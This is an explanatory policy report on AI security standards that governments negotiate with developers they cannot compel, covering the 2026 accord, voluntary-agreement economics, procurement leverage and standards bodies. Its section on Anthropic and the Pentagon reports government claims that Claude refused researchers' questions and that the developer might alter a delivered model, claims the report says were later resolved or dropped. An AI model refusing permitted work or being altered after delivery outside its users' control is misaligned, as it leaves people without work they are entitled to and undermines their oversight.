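# AI security standards agreed with developers the government does not control

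## What a jointly set security standard is, and where government control ends

A jointly set security standard for AI is a written set of requirements that a government and the developers of powerful models work out together, usually because the government cannot impose one. On 3 December 2026, six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met Trump administration officials and agreed on dates for controls that no federal law requires. According to a White House statement carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date, a weaker promise. The dates implement an accord that technology executives signed with President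 Trump in September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that misses a date faces no fine under it.

The argument for a common standard starts from competition. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the US research organization RAND, point out that a company racing to build the most capable model may think security slows it down, especially if it believes its rivals are not taking the same precautions. Shared requirements ease this problem if each firm trusts that the others face the same ones. On the other hand, developers already have a commercial interest in preventing theft of their models, several have published security frameworks without being legally required to, and strict requirements may burden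 small firms most or help competitors in countries with laxer rules. Mitch and colleagues take these objections seriously but doubt that market incentives are enough when the thief is a capable foreign state.

### The terms

Several words in this field sound alike and mean different things.

- Deployment means putting an AI model to use, whether by public release, by access for selected customers, or inside the company that built it. A company that gives its own engineers a new coding model has deployed it, even if no customer can reach it.
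- A security standard is a written set of requirements meant to keep a model from being stolen or misused and from acting on systems without authorization. An older standard of the same type, for payment-card data, has twelve requirements for the merchants, banks and processors that handle the data.
- A voluntary standard is one that no law obliges a party to adopt, though contracts, customers or courts may make it costly to ignore. The payment-card standard is an example: an industry council wrote it, not a legislature.
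- An audit is an examination of an organization's controls against stated criteria, ending in a report. In 2019 auditors looked at a sample of US defense contractors and found, among other failings, missing multifactor authentication. The Defense Department had until then let contractors vouch for themselves in signed statements, or attestations.
- Certification is a formal statement, by someone other than the firm, that the firm meets a standard. In the card industry an outside scan of a firm's network can count towards it. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some scanners missed known flaws, so that firms with serious weaknesses still got their certificates.
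- Accreditation is recognition by an authoritative body that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent. A public agency that examined AI auditing firms and listed the ones that passed would be accrediting them.

A company can be audited by an outside firm without receiving a certificate, and a certificate can come from a firm that nobody has accredited. These differences already matter for the September accord, which provides for an external auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise of an external audit but undergo very different examinations.

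### Four ways control can be missing

Governments negotiate when some part of ordinary regulation is out of reach. Which part it is decides what they can still do.

The plainest gap in government control is a missing statute. An agency cannot fine, inspect or shut down a domestic company unless a law gives it the power, and in late 2026 the US federal government largely lacked that power over its own AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes a pending bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three more serious proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give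 the government power to block dangerous models. One of these, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalize what the administration already does. A government without a statute may therefore still have a good deal of influence over what companies release, but it cannot force a company to comply or punish one that agrees and then stops.

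The American gap is at the federal level, and state laws are narrowing it. *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules by the lawyer Tam, lists a California law, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. State law may therefore require a developer to do some of what it has voluntarily promised the federal government. Legal requirements can also lapse, as when the federal program for securing high-risk chemical plants lost its statutory authority in 2023. The agency in charge can no longer enforce it.

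However well a government drafts its laws, it cannot inspect a foreign developer or collect a fine from it if the company has no offices, staff or assets within reach. The government can still control what its own agencies buy and the terms on which foreign firms may sell in its territory. Because its reach is limited, domestic companies can object that strict rules would bind them but not their foreign rivals.

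Publishing a model's weights removes a different set of remedies. The weights are the trained parameters that make a model work, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them, cut off a dangerous user or force an update. The shutdown bill would direct companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, but no company can stop a copy running on someone else's computer. A standard for such a model has to impose its requirements before release or bind someone other than the developer, such as a firm that hosts the model for customers.

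The last gap, and the easiest to overlook, arises when a regulator has every power it needs but too few people, or too little understanding, to use them. The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers more than a million providers, insurers and related organizations. Mitch and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators enforcing it fell by 30 percent, at one point to 60, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. A regulator's knowledge can also become outdated. Reviewers found that the chemical-plant program had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and some plants no longer thought it relevant to them. A government in this position cannot rely on routine inspection or on its own detailed technical rules, and a new statute will not help unless it comes with money and expertise.

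AI may be an especially hard case of this kind. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all developers of the most advanced models, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, partly because it becomes harder to see why they act as they do (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). Her institute is arguing for a particular policy, but a regulator with full legal powers would face the difficulty she describes just as much as one with none.

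The gaps can also coincide. When a foreign company publishes its model's weights, the government can neither inspect the company nor recall the model.

### Three routes to a shared standard

A government that cannot dictate a standard has three main ways to get one. It can work through a standards body, a usually private organization whose members write technical standards by consensus under fixed procedures. It can negotiate directly with developers. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. It can also use co-regulation, in which a law gives some effect to a code that industry helped write. For example, US electricity companies developed security standards through their own industry group, and the federal government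 later approved and enforced them.

### What a compliance regime needs

Whichever route a government takes, the resulting system has to get firms to do things they would otherwise put off. To learn what such systems have in common, Mitch and colleagues compared security regimes from other American industries, read the related literature, and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Their text refers to seven regimes, but their overview lists eight.

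| Regime | What it protects | Who runs it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards | High-risk chemical sites | Department of Homeland Security | Federal statute, expired 2023 |
| Critical Infrastructure Protection standards | The electricity grid | The industry body NERC, with a federal regulator | Federal statute of 2005 |
| Nuclear reactor regulation | Nuclear power plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Licenses under federal statute |
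| HIPAA | Patients' health information | Department of Health and Human Services | Federal statute |
| National Industrial Security Program | Classified information held by contractors | A Defense Department agency | Executive order and contracts |
| Defense acquisition clause 252.204-7012 | Defense information on contractors' systems | Defense Department | Contract clause |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that federal agencies use | Federal government | Authorization for federal use |
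| Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard | Payment-card data | An industry council | The industry's own rules |

Four of the eight cases rest on a statute that binds a whole class of firms. Three apply only to firms that want government business or government data, and only the payment-card standard operates without the state. The sample therefore leans towards cases where someone could compel firms to comply or exclude them, and its lessons are less certain to apply to a government that can do neither.

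The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the text. The interviews took place during a change of administration, some federal experts were reluctant to take part, and relatively few interviewees currently worked at AI companies. The regimes are nearly all American in design, and some of their features may reflect political bargains more than good engineering. Most importantly, so little public data exists on how secure the covered firms are that Mitch and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion about which approach yields the best security. Their comparative ratings of governance models for AI therefore rest on judgment rather than measurement. The cases do support a more modest claim about compliance. All the regimes had four elements to some extent, and where one was weak, fewer firms complied with the standard.

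Institutional capacity, meaning the authority, money and expertise to run the regime, comes first because the other elements depend on it. NERC, the electricity industry's body, spent years overseeing a voluntary regime that some companies did not fully follow. It eventually asked Congress for legal powers, which it got in 2005. FedRAMP, which vets cloud services for federal agencies, had the authority but could not keep up with applications, and some agencies used services it had not authorized.

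A standard also needs requirements clear enough for an outsider to judge whether a firm meets them. They may prescribe particular measures or set an outcome and leave the means to the firm. AI developers had no common set of requirements when Mitch and colleagues wrote. The security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on various outside standards and differed over when stronger protection becomes necessary. A government comparing two such companies has no single standard to apply to both.

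Verification covers audits, inspections, reports, automated monitoring and attestations, and the evidence on it is among the clearest in the study. In its early years, the health-privacy regime relied mainly on firms' self-assessments. When the department began to audit a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, including organizations without basic safeguards for electronic records. The same pattern occurred among defense contractors, and many of them now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, but they are good reason to distrust a standard that relies only on signed statements.

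Enforcement means imposing consequences for failing to meet a standard. Mitch and colleagues find three forms: penalties, the withdrawal of benefits, and public disclosure of who has failed. A government needs a law to impose fines, but it can often withdraw a contract or publish a failure without a new one. Enforcing a negotiated standard therefore depends heavily on whether the developer wants something that the government can take away.

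## Finding out what would make a developer agree

Before talks begin, a government can estimate the most expensive standard a developer would accept. Economists worked out the reasoning in the 1990s for agreements on pollution. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli 1997) models firms that join an agreement because a law might otherwise follow. According to Segerson and Wu (2006), *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli 1998) models a regulator negotiating with one firm or an industry representative over how much pollution to cut.

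### The most a firm will accept

A simplified version of this reasoning fits in one line. A firm accepts a voluntary standard if

V ≤ pM + B

Here V is what the standard would cost the firm, M is the cost of the mandatory rule it fears, p is the chance of that rule if the firm refuses, and B is whatever else it gains by joining. The condition assumes that signing removes the threat of the mandatory rule and that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it minds a certain loss of $100 million as much as a one-in-four chance of losing $400 million.

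Suppose a developer sees a 25 percent chance of a law that would cost it $400 million. With no other benefit from joining, it should accept any standard that costs up to $100 million. If the chance of the law drops to 5 percent, that ceiling falls to $20 million. Adding a benefit worth $50 million raises the ceilings to $150 million and $70 million. At the lower probability, the benefit makes up most of the total, so a government with a weak threat has to think mainly about what it can offer.

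The figures are invented, and a real government would have to estimate all of them. A few things are easy to get wrong:

- V covers only the extra cost. A developer that already guards its model weights closely gives up little by promising to do so. It also knows its own costs better than the government does, and it gains by overstating them.
- Signing may reduce the threat without removing it. If the chance of a law falls from 25 percent to 10 percent, signing is worth $60 million to the developer, not $100 million.
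- A firm that expects nobody to check can sign and then skip the work, which brings V close to zero. Quick agreement to a demanding text may therefore be a bad sign.

Firms can also spend money to lower p. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) treats the chance of a law as the result of a lobbying contest. Suppose the developer in the example can either sign a standard costing $60 million or lobby until the chance of the law falls to 5 percent. Lobbying would leave it with an expected cost of $20 million from the law, so lobbying is the better choice if the campaign costs less than $40 million. A company's lobbying budget is therefore one of the few clues outsiders have to how much it fears a bill.

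### When each firm waits for the others

A law would usually bind a whole industry. If some firms do enough to prevent one, the rest avoid it without doing anything, so each firm would prefer to leave the work to others.

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) shows this with two identical firms. Left alone, each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16 and will tax both firms at $4 a unit if they miss the target. Firms that join the agreement share the cuts, so a firm that joins alone has to make all of them. The table gives both firms' profits, listing firm 1's first.

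| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If firm 2 joins, firm 1 does better by staying out ($100 against $96). If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 does better by joining ($84 against $64), because the tax would cost it more than the extra cuts. In the stable outcome, therefore, one firm joins and the other free-rides. The regulator still meets its target, but at a higher total cost than if both firms had made cuts.

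A stricter target can make a voluntary agreement fail. If the regulator wants only 12 units, a firm that makes all the cuts alone ends up with $36, the same as it would under the tax. Because a firm gains nothing by volunteering alone, neither firm joining also becomes a stable outcome.

Dawson and Segerson extend the model to many firms and find that in general some join, some do not, and the group still meets the target. This is less comforting for AI security than for pollution, where one factory's extra cuts can make up for another's emissions. Extra guards at one AI company do nothing to prevent the theft of models from a competitor that doesn't follow the standard. The companies that stay out may well be the smaller ones. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free riding by small and medium-sized firms when a trade association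 negotiated for everyone.

One remedy for free riding is to threaten every firm with a penalty unless all of them join. In the two-firm example, the regulator would tax both firms if either stayed out. A firm whose rival joins would then earn $96 by joining and $64 by refusing, so it would have no reason to free ride. But the regulator has to be willing to punish a firm that cooperated because another did not, and firms may doubt that it would. Threatening only the holdouts avoids this unfairness, but it requires a power that the government can use against a single named company.

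### Does there have to be a threat?

Political scientists call the possibility that the state will impose rules the "shadow of hierarchy". Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation by European industry and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. On this view, p has to be visibly above zero before anyone will negotiate seriously. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, a review by Segerson (2018), cites several scholars who also expect voluntary approaches to work best under a strong threat, but it adds that threats raise problems that financial incentives do not.

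A European attempt to standardize freight containers shows one such problem. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes how companies that combined road and rail transport met in a committee of CEN, a European standards body, and by May 1997 had a preliminary agreement on two container designs. In 2003 the European Commission tried to speed up the process by proposing to recognize the designs as official standards and hinting that it would legislate if industry did not adopt them. Road, short-sea and canal operators, who had stayed out of the committee because taking part cost too much, then joined it to change or block the designs. Canal operators also argued to politicians that many barges could fit only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four. The consensus collapsed, and CEN never called a vote.

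Meyer concludes that the threat caused the damage because it was credible. Firms that would have ignored a voluntary standard had to fight one that might become compulsory. This is a single case, and it is unusual in that the container designs favored some kinds of transport over others. The Commission also refused to say what its legislation would contain, so rumors spread. Still, a government that threatens to turn an AI security standard into law should expect new participants, such as open-weight developers and firms that host models, and should involve them early. It may also help to say from the start whom the law would cover.

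A second body of theory emphasizes B instead. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) treats voluntary environmental programs as clubs. Everyone gets the cleaner air, but only members get the club's good name, which may win them customers or goodwill from regulators. If the name is valuable enough, firms will join without any threat. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a mark that banks or hospitals look for when they choose a model.

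The objection to club theory is that a firm can join the club and still free ride. Delmas and Keller (2005) studied free riding in WasteWise, a voluntary program of the US Environmental Protection Agency. They asked how its likelihood depends on whether members join for their reputation or to cut costs or learn about technology. The distinction is also useful in AI negotiations, because a developer that wants the label can get it by signing, while one that wants to learn how to stop foreign spies benefits only if it does the work. If enough members sign without doing the work, buyers eventually stop trusting the label, and the diligent members lose their reward too.

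### A government that says it will not legislate

The Trump administration has made its threat of legislation less believable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the president praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed the September accord, whose single page refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". The Next Web sees the same problem with the CAISI testing agreements. Companies accept testing partly because they want to avoid legislation, and an administration that prefers light regulation gives them less reason to worry about it.

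A president's statement lowers p, but not to zero. Security spending commits a developer for years, so the developer has to consider what a later Congress or president might do, and bills are already pending. A serious incident could also change minds quickly. But a developer that expects no federal law before the next election will discount the threat heavily. In the example above, a fall in p from 25 percent to 5 percent cut the amount the developer was willing to spend by four-fifths.

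A state law already in force, such as California's, adds nothing to the threat, because a developer has to obey it whether or not it signs a federal agreement. The law does lower V, because the developer has already paid for part of what a federal standard would require. A state law that has not yet passed counts as a threat only if joining the federal standard would help to prevent or satisfy it.

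Officials can also frighten companies into agreeing without a statute. The Next Web suggests that some developers agreed to CAISI testing partly to show that they were cooperative after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. Such pressure may work for a while, but signing gives less protection to a company that thinks officials might punish it for something unrelated, so that company should be willing to concede less in return.

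### What a government can offer or withhold

Legislation is only one source of leverage. The others differ mainly in whom they can reach.

| Lever | Reaches | Misses | Needs a new law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened legislation | Firms with staff, assets or customers in the country | Developers with nothing there; weights already published | Not to make the threat, but to carry it out |
| Procurement | Firms that sell to the government, and their suppliers | Firms that do not want its business | Usually not |
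| Market access | Anyone who sells in the country | Weights that a developer gives away | Usually |
| Liability protection | Firms that fear lawsuits | Firms that victims could not find or could not collect from | Yes |
| Insurance | Firms that want cover or have to carry it | Firms rich enough to bear their own losses | Only to make cover compulsory |
| Research funding | Universities, nonprofits and small developers | The largest companies | Not if money is already available |
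| Help only the state can give | Domestic developers worried about foreign spies | Most foreign developers; developers that publish their weights | Usually not |

Market access is powerful where the market is large, because a developer that refuses loses every customer there and not only the government. It costs the country something as well. If a leading developer decides to stay away, local businesses lose its products, and a small country may find that it needs the model more than the developer needs the sales. (Foreign developers raise further problems, which a later section takes up.)

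Liability protection, often called a safe harbor, limits what victims can claim from a firm that followed the standard. Its value to the firm depends on how likely the firm is to lose in court. For example, if a developer saw a 2 percent chance of a $2 billion judgment, full protection would be worth $40 million to it. Victims, however, lose some of their right to compensation, and if the standard is weak, the protection also removes one of the developer's reasons to exceed it. A government without a statute normally cannot offer this protection alone, because only a legislature can change what courts award.

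Insurers can demand security measures before they sell a policy, and they can charge careless firms more. They need records of past losses to do this, and they have very few for thefts of advanced AI models. The worst accidents might also cause more damage than any insurer could pay for. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor operators to carry insurance and limits their liability. A government could copy part of that without legislation by requiring its own AI suppliers to carry insurance.

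Research funding mostly goes to organizations that cannot afford large computers of their own, so it gives funders little influence over the companies with the most powerful models. It is better suited to influencing the university groups and small firms that release open-weight models, since a funder can ask for safety testing before release, when testing can still make a difference.

The state can offer companies some things they can't buy elsewhere. Mitch and colleagues list intelligence on threats, testing by government hackers who try to break in, and access to the government's programs for vetting staff. The state can also offer classified testing. According to The Next Web, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards so its evaluators can look for dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

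These services are attractive to offer, but withholding them can be awkward. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign state is about to steal a model from a company that refused to sign. Keeping quiet would punish the company but also let the theft happen. Companies can work this out, so a threat to withhold urgent warnings is not very credible. Routine services, such as regular break-in tests or staff vetting, make better rewards because the government can reserve them for members without so obviously harming its own interests. Mitch and colleagues expect little from assistance alone. They rate cooperation without a common standard low on both the security it achieves and the likelihood of compliance.

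### Security as a condition of purchase

Procurement needs no new regulator, only a buyer that insists on its terms. FedRAMP and the defense contract clause both work this way.

Under FedRAMP, a cloud provider first rates its service low, moderate or high according to how much harm a breach could cause. It then documents the security measures for that level and has an independent assessor test them. If the government is satisfied, it authorizes the service, and other agencies can rely on the same review. The provider has to keep monitoring its security and can lose the authorization.

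The defense clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires a company that holds certain defense information to protect it with measures set out by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the same information. The clause therefore also binds companies that have no direct contract with the Pentagon.

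For AI, both arrangements have the same gap, because they protect only the systems that handle the government's data. A developer could run an authorized service for federal agencies and protect every defense document it receives, but keep the weights of its newest commercial model on a system that neither set of rules covers. A government that wants those weights protected has to require that separately in its terms.

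Mitch and colleagues sketch how this might work. The White House budget office would issue guidance, procurement rules would make it part of contracts, and an extension of FedRAMP would authorize developers whose products are secure by design. They rate the idea medium on security, likely compliance and the burden for industry. Developers that do not want federal business could ignore the requirements, and more might do so if the requirements became too strict. Contracts also give the government less influence than their size suggests, because a developer that forgoes one loses only the profit, not the whole price. On a $200 million contract with an assumed margin of 25 percent, that is $50 million.

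### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The hardest fight so far over AI procurement concerned a contract of that size, which Anthropic signed in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the later disagreement over how the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, could use the company's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

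When the talks failed, the department took its business elsewhere. On 3 March 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. This allowed the department to bar its contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) says the department asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. Anthropic therefore stood to lose customers well beyond the Pentagon.

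The Department of War feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a combat operation. As evidence, the government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

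Anthropic replied that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's powers and violated the Constitution. Anthropic had not sabotaged anything, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the company later resolved the problems with refused tasks. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivering it.

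Two courts reached different results on the same facts, largely because the statutes differ. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under a defense procurement law that deals with the risk of interference by an "adversary". The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). That law covers interference by "any person", which the majority read to include a supplier with no hostile intent. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, and attributed the order to the company's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements.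 The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA, like the procurement law, required malice.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the FASCSA designation stands and the California injunction blocks the other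 designation.

The dispute gives mixed evidence on whether the government can use procurement to make a developer agree. The government found a way to put heavy pressure on a single domestic company without a new law, which a threat against holdouts requires. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), the ruling may let agencies use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. But the pressure did not make Anthropic give in, and the government's own needs weakened that pressure. The Next Web reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the Pentagon's blacklist. Anthropic did sign the September accord four days after losing in the appeals court, though nothing public shows that the ruling was the reason.

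The Pentagon used its buying power to remove a developer's limits on how its models could be used, whereas a security standard would often require such limits. A developer asked to train its models to refuse help with cyberattacks could reasonably worry that another agency will later treat those refusals as a supply-chain risk. The government can reduce that worry by deciding, before talks start, which requirements apply to its own use of the models, and by writing that decision into the agreement.

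## Setting the standard in a voluntary standards body

A government with something to offer developers still needs a place to write the standard. The most established is a standards body, where engineers from rival companies, universities and public agencies draft a text under procedures set in advance. Foreign companies may accept such a text more readily than one written by another country's ministry. However, the work takes years, and large companies can afford to send the most people.

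### From proposal to publication

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up together in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for the United Kingdom and ANSI for the United States. These bodies choose the experts and cast the votes, so developers and ministries have no vote of their own.

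Decisions require consensus, which ISO and IEC rules define as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. A company that objects to a clause can delay the text but cannot veto it if enough national bodies want to go ahead.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body submits a scope and outline | Two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote, with four or five of them offering experts | 12 weeks |
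| Working draft | Experts write the text in a working group | The group, by consensus | Months, sometimes over a year |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment and the group revises | The committee, by consensus | At least 8 weeks a round |
| Enquiry draft | All national members of ISO and IEC can vote and comment | Two-thirds of participating bodies in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
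| Final draft | Members vote yes or no (the committee can skip this if the enquiry led to no technical changes) | Same thresholds | 8 weeks |
| Revision | Members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard | The committee | At least every 5 years |

A project normally takes three years from approval to publication. If it goes through every stage, ballots and comment periods take up 40 weeks of that, and drafting takes up most of the rest. National bodies comment clause by clause, usually with replacement wording, and the working group records what it did with each comment. Government experts who want to change a draft need to propose specific wording, because the group can't adopt a general complaint.

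### Europe's late standards

The European counterpart is JTC 21, which two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. Its procedure is similar. Experts draft a standard, the public comments on it in an enquiry, and national members vote. The EU's AI Act depends on this timetable. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some systems used in courts and schools. Companies could then use the standards to show that they comply with the Act.

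European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the committee missed its first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request and 18 months after the original deadline. The others were still in development.

That first standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. SC 42 had already published an international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* lists considering SC 42's work for adoption as part of JTC 21's scope. But the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act, because "risk" means different things in the two texts and their management systems have different aims. JTC 21 had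 to write its own standard. An existing standard can therefore save a government less time than it hopes, especially if it was written for a different purpose.

Commission officials had also reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The review came nearly two years after the request, which left little time to fix them before April.

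In October 2025, the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the formal vote on a standard that passed its public enquiry. They called these steps exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. When the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry are left for the next version, so a security standard could be published with a weakness that somebody has already pointed out.

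In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, citing the missing standards as one reason. No public evidence shows that any company stalled the standards on purpose. Still, a company that would rather face the rules later has little reason to hurry the committee, so a government should avoid making a legal deadline depend on a standard it does not control.

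None of this yet specifically covers the most powerful general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards on them and instead pointed developers to a code of practice.

### A government text that became a standard

Britain got a security standard through a European body much faster by bringing a finished text. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology opened a public consultation on the cyber security of AI in May 2024 and published a voluntary code of practice in January 2025. It then took the code to ETSI, one of Europe's three recognized standards organizations. In April 2025 ETSI issued a technical specification based on the code, a type of document that its own technical committee could approve. The full European standard, EN 304 223, needed approval from national standards organizations, and ETSI announced it in January 2026.

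Turning the British code into a European standard took about a year. The comparison with JTC 21 is not entirely fair, since ETSI was writing one baseline standard while JTC 21 was writing a set with legal consequences. But a complete draft gives a committee something to amend, and companies have less reason to fight a text that creates no legal duty.

The standard has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Most of the duties fall on developers and on "system operators", the businesses that run an AI system, with some for whoever controls the data. The main ones are to:

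- assess threats to the system, including attacks peculiar to AI such as poisoned training data
- keep track of models, data and prompts, and protect them
- secure the infrastructure and check components from suppliers
- test for security before release, and again after major updates
- log what the system and its users do, and watch for unexpected behavior
- publish a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
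- dispose of data and models safely

The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company that claims to follow it must meet every requirement that applies to its role. The standard does not cover systems that academics build only for research and never deploy.

The adoption of EN 304 223 obliges national standards bodies to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. Companies have to follow it only if they sign a contract that names it, although a court might also use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. It also does not give anyone the legal benefits of a standard under the AI Act, because it was not written in response to the Commission's request.

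The standard is also a baseline for AI systems in general. A developer could meet it and still have weak defenses against a foreign intelligence service, and it doesn't set a level of dangerous capability at which a company should hold a model back. A government worried about the most powerful models would have to add requirements on both.

### American drafts and the developers' own forum

The US government has mostly worked by publishing guidance and inviting industry to improve it. NIST, the standards agency, keeps a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls that federal agencies already have to use. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays" for AI, which select and adapt the controls that matter for a particular use. The five proposed overlays covered generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI development. By January 2026 NIST had released an outline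 of the overlay for predictive AI, which is probably the least relevant of the five to powerful new models.

The overlays are voluntary for private companies, but they could spread quickly because agencies know the catalogue and can ask their suppliers to meet the same controls.

CAISI, which also tests models under separate agreements, has concentrated on agents, AI systems that act with limited supervision. In January 2026 it asked for information on how to secure them, and in February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity. At that point the work consisted of questions and plans, and it set no requirements for developers.

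Developers also have their own forum, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. These six companies know the technology and can reach agreement faster than dozens of national delegations. The forum publishes technical reports on testing and managing risks, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

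The forum is a poor substitute for a standards body, however, because its only members are firms that would have to follow the rules. Nvidia and SpaceX, which both signed the September accord, were not among those six members. The forum's reports are most useful to a government as material for drafting a standard that others can then challenge.

### How card companies enforce a private standard

The payment-card industry also wrote its own standard, PCI DSS, but this one carries fines. Mitch and colleagues explain that the industry wanted it because fraud was widespread and one careless participant could endanger the whole payment system. The card brands, including Visa and Mastercard, published the standard in 2004 and set up a council in 2006 to maintain it.

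The council has no power to punish anyone. Enforcement runs through a chain of contracts:

1. A card brand's rules bind the banks that process payments for merchants.
2. Each bank's contract requires its merchants to meet the standard and to reimburse the bank for any penalty they cause.
3. The merchant shows each year that it complies. The largest generally need a formal assessment, and small ones usually fill in a questionnaire.
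4. If a merchant falls short, the brand charges the bank and the bank collects from the merchant. In the worst case the merchant can no longer accept cards.

After hackers broke into the payment network of the US shoe retailer Genesco, Visa charged Genesco's two banks about $13.3 million, nearly all of it to compensate the banks that had issued the affected cards. The fines for breaking the standard came to only $10,000. Genesco had promised to cover its banks' losses, so it had to pay, and in 2013 it sued Visa to get the money back. Card brands and banks rarely publish such charges, so the range often quoted in the payments industry, $5,000 to $100,000 a month, is hard to check.

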